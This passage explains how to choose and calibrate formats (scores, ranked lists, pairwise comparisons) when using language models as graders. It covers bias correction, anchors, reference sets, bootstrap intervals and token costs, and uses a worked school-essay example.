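Two other models gave different results. Llama 3.3-70B's ρ did not exceed 0.140 in any format, and GPT-oss-120B did best with groups, at 0.338. With GPT-oss-120B, Elo ratings were slightly more generous than direct scores, so comparison doesn't guarantee better placement even after stretching. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that they studied one conference in one year, ran most configurations only once, and used shorter prompts for the two open models in four of the five formats. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may be less generous, as GPT-5.4 was in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. Ordering differs from placement whichever model is used, but the size of the errors varies by model.

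### Scores given inside a list

A model can be asked for a score next to each rank to show how good the item is, but that score may depend on the other items in the list. In an early run, Huang and Zhou grouped papers of similar quality, and one group contained five papers that reviewers had rated between 1.0 and 1.4. GPT-4o-mini scored them 8, 6, 5, 7 and 8. When they later mixed the groups at random, the paper that had scored 7 received 5, 4 and 5. Its first score was apparently higher because the other papers in its group were also weak.

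In the search tests by Godfrey and colleagues, judges' scores from a list were also more often worse than separate scores than better. This was true by AUROC and by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which falls sharply when irrelevant documents get high scores. By AUPRC, both ways of ranking lists gave significantly worse scores in 17 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. In 10, at least one gave significantly better scores. (The paper's introduction gives the 17 for AUPRC and 15 for AUROC, while its results section swaps them.)

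The effect depended on the dataset. When GPT-4o gave scores in the sliding window instead of separately, its AUPRC fell from 0.876 to 0.812 on questions about Covid-19 but rose from 0.551 to 0.652 on SciFact. The other three models changed in the same directions. Yet asking for scores hardly affected GPT-4o's rankings, so a list can have a good top ten and still contain poor scores.

AUPRC and AUROC test whether one threshold can separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Adding two points to every score changes neither metric, so they don't test whether that threshold matches the one defined on the scale. A user who needs a 7 to mean "good match" has to check that separately.

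### Correcting the level

The simplest fix is to move the threshold, as Huang and Zhou did. Choosing the new threshold requires either the share of items that should pass or a sample of items that people have already passed or failed. A share also works with ranks, since the teacher can pass the top 40% of a list. But the share is only reliable if the new items are as good as the ones it came from. A teacher who applied it separately to the strong and the weak class would pass the same share of each.

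Ties can also make it impossible to set the right threshold. In the Swiss tournament on the full set of papers, the threshold fell among 1,819 papers with identical scores, of which 1,123 belonged below it and 696 above.

A user who needs corrected scores, not just decisions, can shift and stretch the judge's scores to match the human average and spread. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) mention this option in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, but they evaluated the models only on ranks. They had six open models score 2,267 British grant applications from 1 to 6. In one funding call, the average score was 4.37 from humans and 4.70 from Gemma 3 27B, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.29. An application that Gemma scored 4.99 is one standard deviation above Gemma's average, so its corrected score would be 4.37 + 0.82 = 5.19.

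With a weak judge, this correction makes individual scores look more informative than they are. If the judge's scores have a correlation of r with human scores whose standard deviation is s, the average squared error after matching the average and spread is

2(1 − r)s²

Giving every application the human average produces a squared error of s², so the correction does better only if r is above 0.5. Gemma's average rank correlation with reviewers was 0.26. If the ordinary correlation was similar, matching the human spread would produce 48% more squared error than giving every application the human average. Multiplying each corrected score's distance from the average by r minimises the error, but then few applications score far above or below average.

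### Fitting a mapping to human scores

A monotone mapping converts each judge score into an expected human score, and a higher judge score never converts to a lower one. Isotonic regression finds the monotone mapping that best fits a set of items with both judge and human scores. Suppose essays that a judge scored 6, 7 and 8 have average human scores of 3.0, 5.2 and 4.8, with the same number of essays at each judge score. The 6 becomes 3.0. The human averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so both judge scores become 5.0, the mean of 5.2 and 4.8.

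*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression with 330 scores from expert panels to correct a jury of models that was too strict. This removed the average difference from the experts but narrowed the range of scores, because the mapping raised them all and none could exceed 5.

A monotone mapping can't correct the order of two items if the judge has them the wrong way round. If the judge scored A above B, A's converted score is at least as high as B's, so a mistake in their order either stays or becomes a tie. If the mapping also keeps different scores different, ρ and τ-b don't change. Landesberg proves the corresponding result for picking the best answer. A mapping that also uses other information, such as answer length, can change the order, but not necessarily for the better.

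Scores from judges that differ in strictness need a further adjustment. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each judge's severity, each task's difficulty and each system's ability together, so a system doesn't gain from having a lenient judge. The judges have to share some tasks or systems, because otherwise a judge's strictness can't be separated from the weakness of the answers it scored. Human scores are still needed to relate the results to the human scale.

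### Matching a known distribution

Quantile matching gives an item the human score at the same point in the distribution:

converted score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ returns the human score with the same share of human scores at or below it. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3.

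This also works for list positions. If the teacher's marks last year were one 5, three 4s, three 3s, two 2s and one 1, the first of this year's ten essays gets a 5, the next three get a 4, and so on. The method doesn't need human scores for the new items, but it assumes that this year's essays are as good as last year's, so if the whole class improves, the marks won't reflect it.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods of correcting scores on five collections with human marks from 1 to 5. The main judges included GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised exact agreement with human marks to 55%. The median ρ with human marks was 0.494 before and after correction.

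They estimated the distributions from items with human marks, and needed surprisingly few. Across the methods that learned from one item or small batch at a time, stopping after 100 marked items gave errors about 9% above the lowest each run reached, and stopping after 200 reduced that to 5% or 6%. But no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own marking guide. A score of 4 may mean something different on each question, so no single correction works for all of them.

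### Anchors of known quality

Anchors are items whose quality the user already knows. The physics study put 25 anchors in the prompt, taken from five submissions spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. The models' average errors were 10 to 25 marks out of 100 without anchors or a marking guide, and 3 to 6 marks with both.

The anchors did not improve the order, but human markers hardly agreed on it themselves, with an average ρ of 0.054 between two markers. Their averaged marks therefore varied little. By a rough calculation, giving every submission the same mark would have been off by only two or three marks, so an average error of three marks is no evidence that a judge can tell these essays apart.

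Huang and Zhou's anchors did not even correct the level of the scores. They had chosen papers on which all reviewers agreed, and few of those were very good or very bad, so the scores of the three anchors for a typical paper averaged close to the middle of the scale. The anchors also seemed to have little effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores. In one case the anchors had scores of 5, 3 and 3, and GPT-4o-mini gave a 7 to a paper that every reviewer had scored 1.

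Another way to use anchors is to hide their marks and have the judge rank them with the new items, much as Kim and colleagues placed new texts among ones with known strengths. Suppose the teacher adds three essays that the panel marked 4, 3 and 2 to each class's list, and the judge orders everything correctly:

- Strong class: K > L > M > anchor 4 > anchor 3 > anchor 2
- Weak class: anchor 4 > anchor 3 > P > anchor 2 > Q > R

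K and P no longer look alike, because K is better than a 4, while P lies between a 2 and a 3 and fails. The anchors also connect the two lists, so a Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model can put all six essays on one scale.

This takes only a few marked items, but their marks have to be reliable, preferably averages from several graders. These anchors also have to cover the range of the new items. The list shows that K, L and M are all above a 4 but not by how much. For a pass or fail decision, anchors close to the pass mark are the most useful. If a judge correctly places an essay above or below one such anchor 80% of the time, a majority vote over five is right 94% of the time, provided the errors are independent, which they aren't if the judge overrates that essay for its length or style.

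## How should the format be chosen for a new grading task?

No format did best in every test, so anyone with a new grading task has to try several on a sample of their own items. Suppose a school has 2,000 essays to grade. Two teachers mark 100 of them by hand, the language model grades the same 100 in each format, and the school checks which format agrees best with the teachers before grading the rest.

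### Start from the decision

What the school should compare depends on how it will use the grades:

| Use of the grades | What to compare |
|---|---|
| A full order | ρ and τ-b over all the items |
| The best of a few | How often the judge picks the best item in a group, and recovery |
| A pass mark | κ and both kinds of wrong decision, with each format's own threshold |
| Tracking over time | Average difference from human marks on a fixed set of items |

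A good result on one row may not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy at picking the best answer did not always match how well it ranked the systems that wrote the answers. Landesberg estimates that a judge picking the best of four answers needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 for 50% recovery and 0.76 for 75%.

Tracking progress over time requires a stable scale. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that comparisons suffer less than scores when a new model or prompt shifts the scale. But a ranking of only this year's essays can't show whether the year group has improved overall. With either format, the school should keep a set of marked essays and regrade them whenever the judge changes. If it ranks essays in lists, it should mix the marked essays in with the new ones.

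### Mark a reference set

The school should draw the 100 essays at random from the 2,000. Deliberately picking some very good and very bad ones would make every format look better than it will be in use, so Huang and Zhou recommend testing on a sample with the same spread of quality as the real pool.

Most published advice on sample size is about testing whether a model can replace a human annotator, not about choosing a format. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items and uses three human annotations per item. Models that passed its test with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) needed 100 to 150 items at the stricter of two settings, and the best model failed on three datasets regardless of the number of items.

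Two independent marks per essay let the school estimate the noise in its reference. In *LEXam* (2025), a test of legal reasoning, three legal experts marked 50 answers. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70, although they differed by nearly two points out of ten. If two teachers' marks also correlate at 0.70, their average has a reliability of 0.82 and a noise ceiling of 0.91. Marking more essays is usually better than adding markers. Four marks per essay would raise the ceiling to 0.95, but the same 200 marks would then cover 50 essays instead of 100 and make every confidence interval about 40% wider.

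Human agreement can also be too low for any test to work. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) reports both the correlation between human raters and the judge's correlation with them. For how well a voice assistant handled accents, the correlation between human raters was only 0.08, so there was almost no human agreement for a judge to match. For audio clarity, it was 0.47, and the confidence interval for the judge's correlation with the raters was 0.00 to 0.30, so the judge was worse than a person.

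*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge whose correlation with people is below about 0.45 (a squared correlation of 0.2). The advice is for studies that combine human and model labels, but it is a reasonable minimum here too. On Huang and Zhou's sample of conference papers, one direct score from GPT-4o-mini fell below this minimum (0.422), and the average of five was just above it (0.482).

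### Work out the cost

Say each essay is 500 tokens long and the instructions take 200. For 100 essays, the judge has to read:

| Method | Calls | Essays read, counting repeats | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each essay once | 100 | 100 | 70,000 |
| Score each essay five times | 500 | 500 | 350,000 |
| Lists of ten, each essay shown five times | 50 | 500 | 260,000 |
| All pairs, one order | 4,950 | 9,900 | 5,940,000 |
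| All pairs, both orders | 9,900 | 19,800 | 11,880,000 |

To make the 50 lists, a program shuffles the essays and divides them into ten lists of ten. It does this five times, so each essay shares a list with an average of about 38 of the other 99.

Users pay for tokens rather than calls, and the lists take 3.7 times as many tokens as scoring once, though half as many calls. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), token use generally grows in proportion to the number of items for scoring and for a single list, but with the square of that number for comparing all pairs.

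*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compared pairwise and list ranking on 15 engineering test cases. Comparing all pairs took 105 calls, 42 minutes and $0.47, while ranking the cases in one list took a single call, 98 seconds and $0.02. Pairwise comparison was no more accurate, with a ρ of 0.854 against 0.864 for the list, though 15 items are too few to show a small difference.

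The number of calls matters more when the judge reasons before answering, because it writes new reasoning in every call and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, comparing all pairs in both orders would add 9.9 million output tokens. Ranking the 50 lists would add 50,000, or somewhat more if the judge reasons for longer about ten essays than about two.

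A pairwise ranking can use only some of the pairs. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), a survey, describes sorting algorithms that choose which pairs to compare. These need roughly n × log₂ n comparisons for n items, or about 660 for 100 essays, but one wrong answer can badly misplace an essay. The other option is to compare a random share of the pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes work in which a Bradley–Terry model was slightly better than counting wins when only some pairs were available, and about equal when all were.

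### Run four formats

The school can set its budget at the 260,000 tokens that the lists need, and run:

- **Plain scores:** one number per essay. This uses only 70,000 tokens and shows whether the extra spending achieves anything.
- **Averaged scores:** three or four runs per essay, with the options in the marking guide in a different order each time. If the school can see the token probabilities, it should average probability-weighted scores.
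- **Shuffled lists:** the 50 lists, combined with a Plackett–Luce model.
- **Group scores:** the same 50 groups, but with a score for each essay instead of a ranking. Each essay's result is the average of its five scores.

All four prompts need the same marking guide and examples, because the prompt can matter more than the format. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge the structure of long scientific surveys. The model matched expert preferences 42% of the time with a plain prompt, 72% with a marking guide, and 15% with a guide and reference material.

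Items should be grouped at random. When Huang and Zhou grouped papers of similar quality, group scores correlated with human scores at ρ = 0.155, compared with 0.278 to 0.343 for random groups. Papers near the start of the prompt also got higher scores regardless of quality, so each item should appear in a different position each time it is scored.

The school also has to check for failed replies. GPT-oss-120B returned no usable group scores for any of Huang and Zhou's 232 papers until they raised its output limit from 500 to 2,000 tokens. When Wang and colleagues found no valid score in a reply, they recorded the lowest score, 1. That is harmless if failures are rare, but otherwise it makes good essays look bad. It is safer to count the failures and run those prompts again.

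A school that also wants to compare several models and prompts can save money by testing them in stages. Salinas and colleagues ran every configuration on a ninth of their data, the best third on a third of the data, and the best ninth on all of it. This costs a third as much as testing every configuration on all the data. They searched 4,480 configurations for about $2,000. The top result in such a search is probably due partly to chance, so the school should test the winning configuration again on essays not used in the search.

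### Compare the results

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference between two formats. A program randomly draws 100 essays from the 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each essay's human mark and both formats' results together, computes ρ for each format on the drawn essays, and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which format is better.

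If the essays answer several different questions, the program should draw whole questions. Landesberg drew whole prompts for the same reason, and the audio study drew whole sessions. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) tested how the choice of what to redraw affects 95% intervals for the correlation of a metric that ranks summarisation systems. When they redrew only the texts, the intervals contained the correlation on held-back systems and texts 58% to 70% of the time. Redrawing both the systems and the texts raised this to between 82% and 98%.

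The bootstrap leaves out one source of error, which is that the judge would give different answers on another day. Huang and Zhou's three runs with random groups had ρ values of 0.278, 0.295 and 0.343, a wider spread than the gap between many formats. The school should therefore run each format at least twice and report how well the runs agree. Agreement between runs also shows whether averaging is worthwhile. If single runs have a correlation of r with each other, and their errors are independent, averaging k runs multiplies the correlation with the reference by about

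√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

On the full set of conference papers, separate runs of direct scoring had an average correlation of only 0.363 with each other, so averaging five runs would raise the correlation with the reference by about 43%. If the correlation between runs were 0.9, the gain would be only 4%, because the remaining errors would be ones the judge makes every time.

Chen and colleagues compute accuracy, ρ and τ-b within each group of answers and report the average of each. The school should report the share of tied pairs alongside these, since τ-b can favour a weak judge with many ties. For small groups, it also needs to know how high random rankings can score. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which models rank experiments by their expected results, scored 4,000 random rankings for each task. On tasks with fewer than seven experiments, a model needed an average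 ρ of 0.71 to 0.80 to beat 95% of the random rankings.

A final check uses only items with close reference scores. The comparisons behind Huang and Zhou's Elo ratings ordered 64.5% of all pairs correctly, but more than 75% of pairs at least four points apart, so a sample of mostly easy pairs would have made them look more accurate. In a small pilot, Landesberg had one model write four answers to each of 24 prompts. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with those of a stronger judge, yet its recovery was only 2.2%. The school can use pairs of essays whose marks are less than a point apart but which both teachers put in the same order. It can leave out pairs on which the teachers disagree, because those mostly measure noise in the reference.

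### Why 30 essays are too few

Suppose the school marks only 30 essays, and ρ comes out at 0.6 for scores and 0.7 for lists. The standard formula for a 95% interval, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth give, is

tanh(arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(n − 3))

For a ρ of 0.6, arctanh(ρ) is 0.693 and the margin is 1.96 × 1.086 / 5.196 = 0.410. The limits are tanh(0.283) and tanh(1.103), or 0.28 and 0.80. For a ρ of 0.7, the limits are 0.42 and 0.86.

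Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because both formats graded the same essays and probably share some errors. The interval for the difference also depends on how closely the two formats agree with each other. Say their correlation is 0.7. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, sets out a method that combines the separate intervals:

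lower limit = 0.1 − √(0.281² + 0.202² − 2 × 0.54 × 0.281 × 0.202) = −0.14

Here 0.281 is the distance from 0.7 down to its lower limit, and 0.202 is the distance from 0.6 up to its upper limit. The correlation between the two estimates, 0.54, follows from the three correlations already given. The same calculation with the opposite limits gives an upper limit of 0.37. So the lists could be much better than the scores or moderately worse.

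*cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) is a free program and website that does this calculation. It treats ρ as an ordinary correlation, which makes the interval slightly too narrow, at −0.11 to 0.35. García‐Pérez also tested ten significance tests for this kind of comparison and advised against five of them. None of the other five worked on every kind of uneven data he tried. Bunched scores are very uneven, so the school should use the bootstrap for its results and the formulas only for planning.

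For planning, a rough figure is enough. By the Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin formula, one of the ten tests, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.6 and 0.7 requires:

| Correlation between the two formats | Essays needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370 |
| 0.7 | 243 |
| 0.9 | 90 |

These figures are for ordinary correlations, and ρ needs perhaps a fifth more. With 100 essays and a correlation of 0.7 between the formats, the gap has to be about 0.15 before the school is likely to detect it. Smaller gaps can easily reverse. Direct scoring was slightly ahead of Elo on Huang and Zhou's 232 papers, but Elo led by 0.353 to 0.293 on the 126 with citation data.

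If the interval includes zero, the school can reasonably choose the cheaper format, or the one that gives usable levels if it needs them.

### Rank first, then score

A school that needs both a fine order and a level can combine formats. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, tested a complete design of this kind on search results. Their judge reads documents in groups of ten and gives each a number, but the program keeps only the preferences that the numbers imply within the group. A Bradley–Terry model turns these preferences into a strength, θ, for each document. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether its topic fits the query to whether it covers the topic in depth. The program fits

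probability of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

where β is the difficulty of the question and γ is how sharply it separates documents. These are the same for every query. The shift α and the stretch τ belong to one query and place its documents on the common scale.

In the example of the strong and weak classes, the questions might include whether an essay states a position and whether it answers an objection. K and P each came first in their own class, but K's class would get far more yes answers, so K would end up well above P.

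Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against grades from 46 people. After this adjustment, the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The adjustment can't change the order within a query, so the gain isn't evidence that ranking orders items better than scoring does. The common scale comes from the judge's own answers, so a lenient judge would produce a lenient scale. A school with a pass mark would still need some marked essays to work out where the pass mark falls on that scale.

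### Score first, then compare the ties

The opposite design scores all the items first, then compares only those that tie. Comparing every tied pair still takes many calls. If 100 essays fall into groups of 5, 20, 40, 25 and 10 across five scores, there are 1,325 tied pairs, or 2,650 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Ranking each group in shuffled lists instead takes about as many tokens as ranking all 100 essays that way, because the judge still reads every essay five times.

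The design saves money when only one tie matters. Suppose a committee has ten grants to award, and eight applications score 5 while twelve score 4. The committee needs to compare only the twelve to fill the last two places. Having the model rank all twelve five times, with the list shuffled each time, would be enough. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 132 calls. However, a good application that the judge wrongly scored 3 would still be left out.

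The evidence for the comparison step is mixed. GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the pairs it had tied, but comparing all four answers to a prompt did worse than scoring them. Landesberg simulated using only four of the six comparisons, to bring the cost closer to that of scoring. Recovery was still lower than with scores, at 14.5% versus 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% versus 79.8% for GPT-5. A committee should therefore test the comparison step on groups as large as those it will grade.

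Some pairs stay tied even after comparison. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) uses the search engine's order when two documents have equal totals. Essays have no such earlier order, but a probability-weighted score can break ties instead.

Other benchmarks keep both formats for different purposes. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models form hypotheses, uses head-to-head comparisons for its main ranking and scores for diagnosis. In its scientific subjects, 95% to 98% of the scores were 4 or higher out of 5. The rankings from the two formats had a Kendall's τ of 0.52 to 0.82, depending on the subject, so the choice of format affects the ranking. The correlation doesn't show which ranking is right.

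### Where to spend human time

Once the judge has graded all 2,000 essays, the teachers can mark some of those it is likely to get wrong. Landesberg used the reference labels to decide a quarter of 500 prompts. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gaps between the top two scores captured only 5% of the possible gain over a random choice. Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval with each score, and choosing the prompts with the widest intervals, captured 26%, even though the intervals were too narrow and contained the reference only 74% of the time.

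Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a similar division of work for estimating averages. The model rates every item, people rate a sample, and more of the human ratings go to the kinds of item for which the model predicts those ratings poorly.

When the task is to decide which items meet a pass mark, *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* proposes using a Bradley–Terry ranking to find the papers near the threshold and giving those papers extra human reviewers. A rough order is enough, since a person makes the final decision. This approach saves the most reviewing effort when few items are near the threshold. At ICLR 2025, so many papers had average scores close to the threshold that the borderline group could include most of the submissions.
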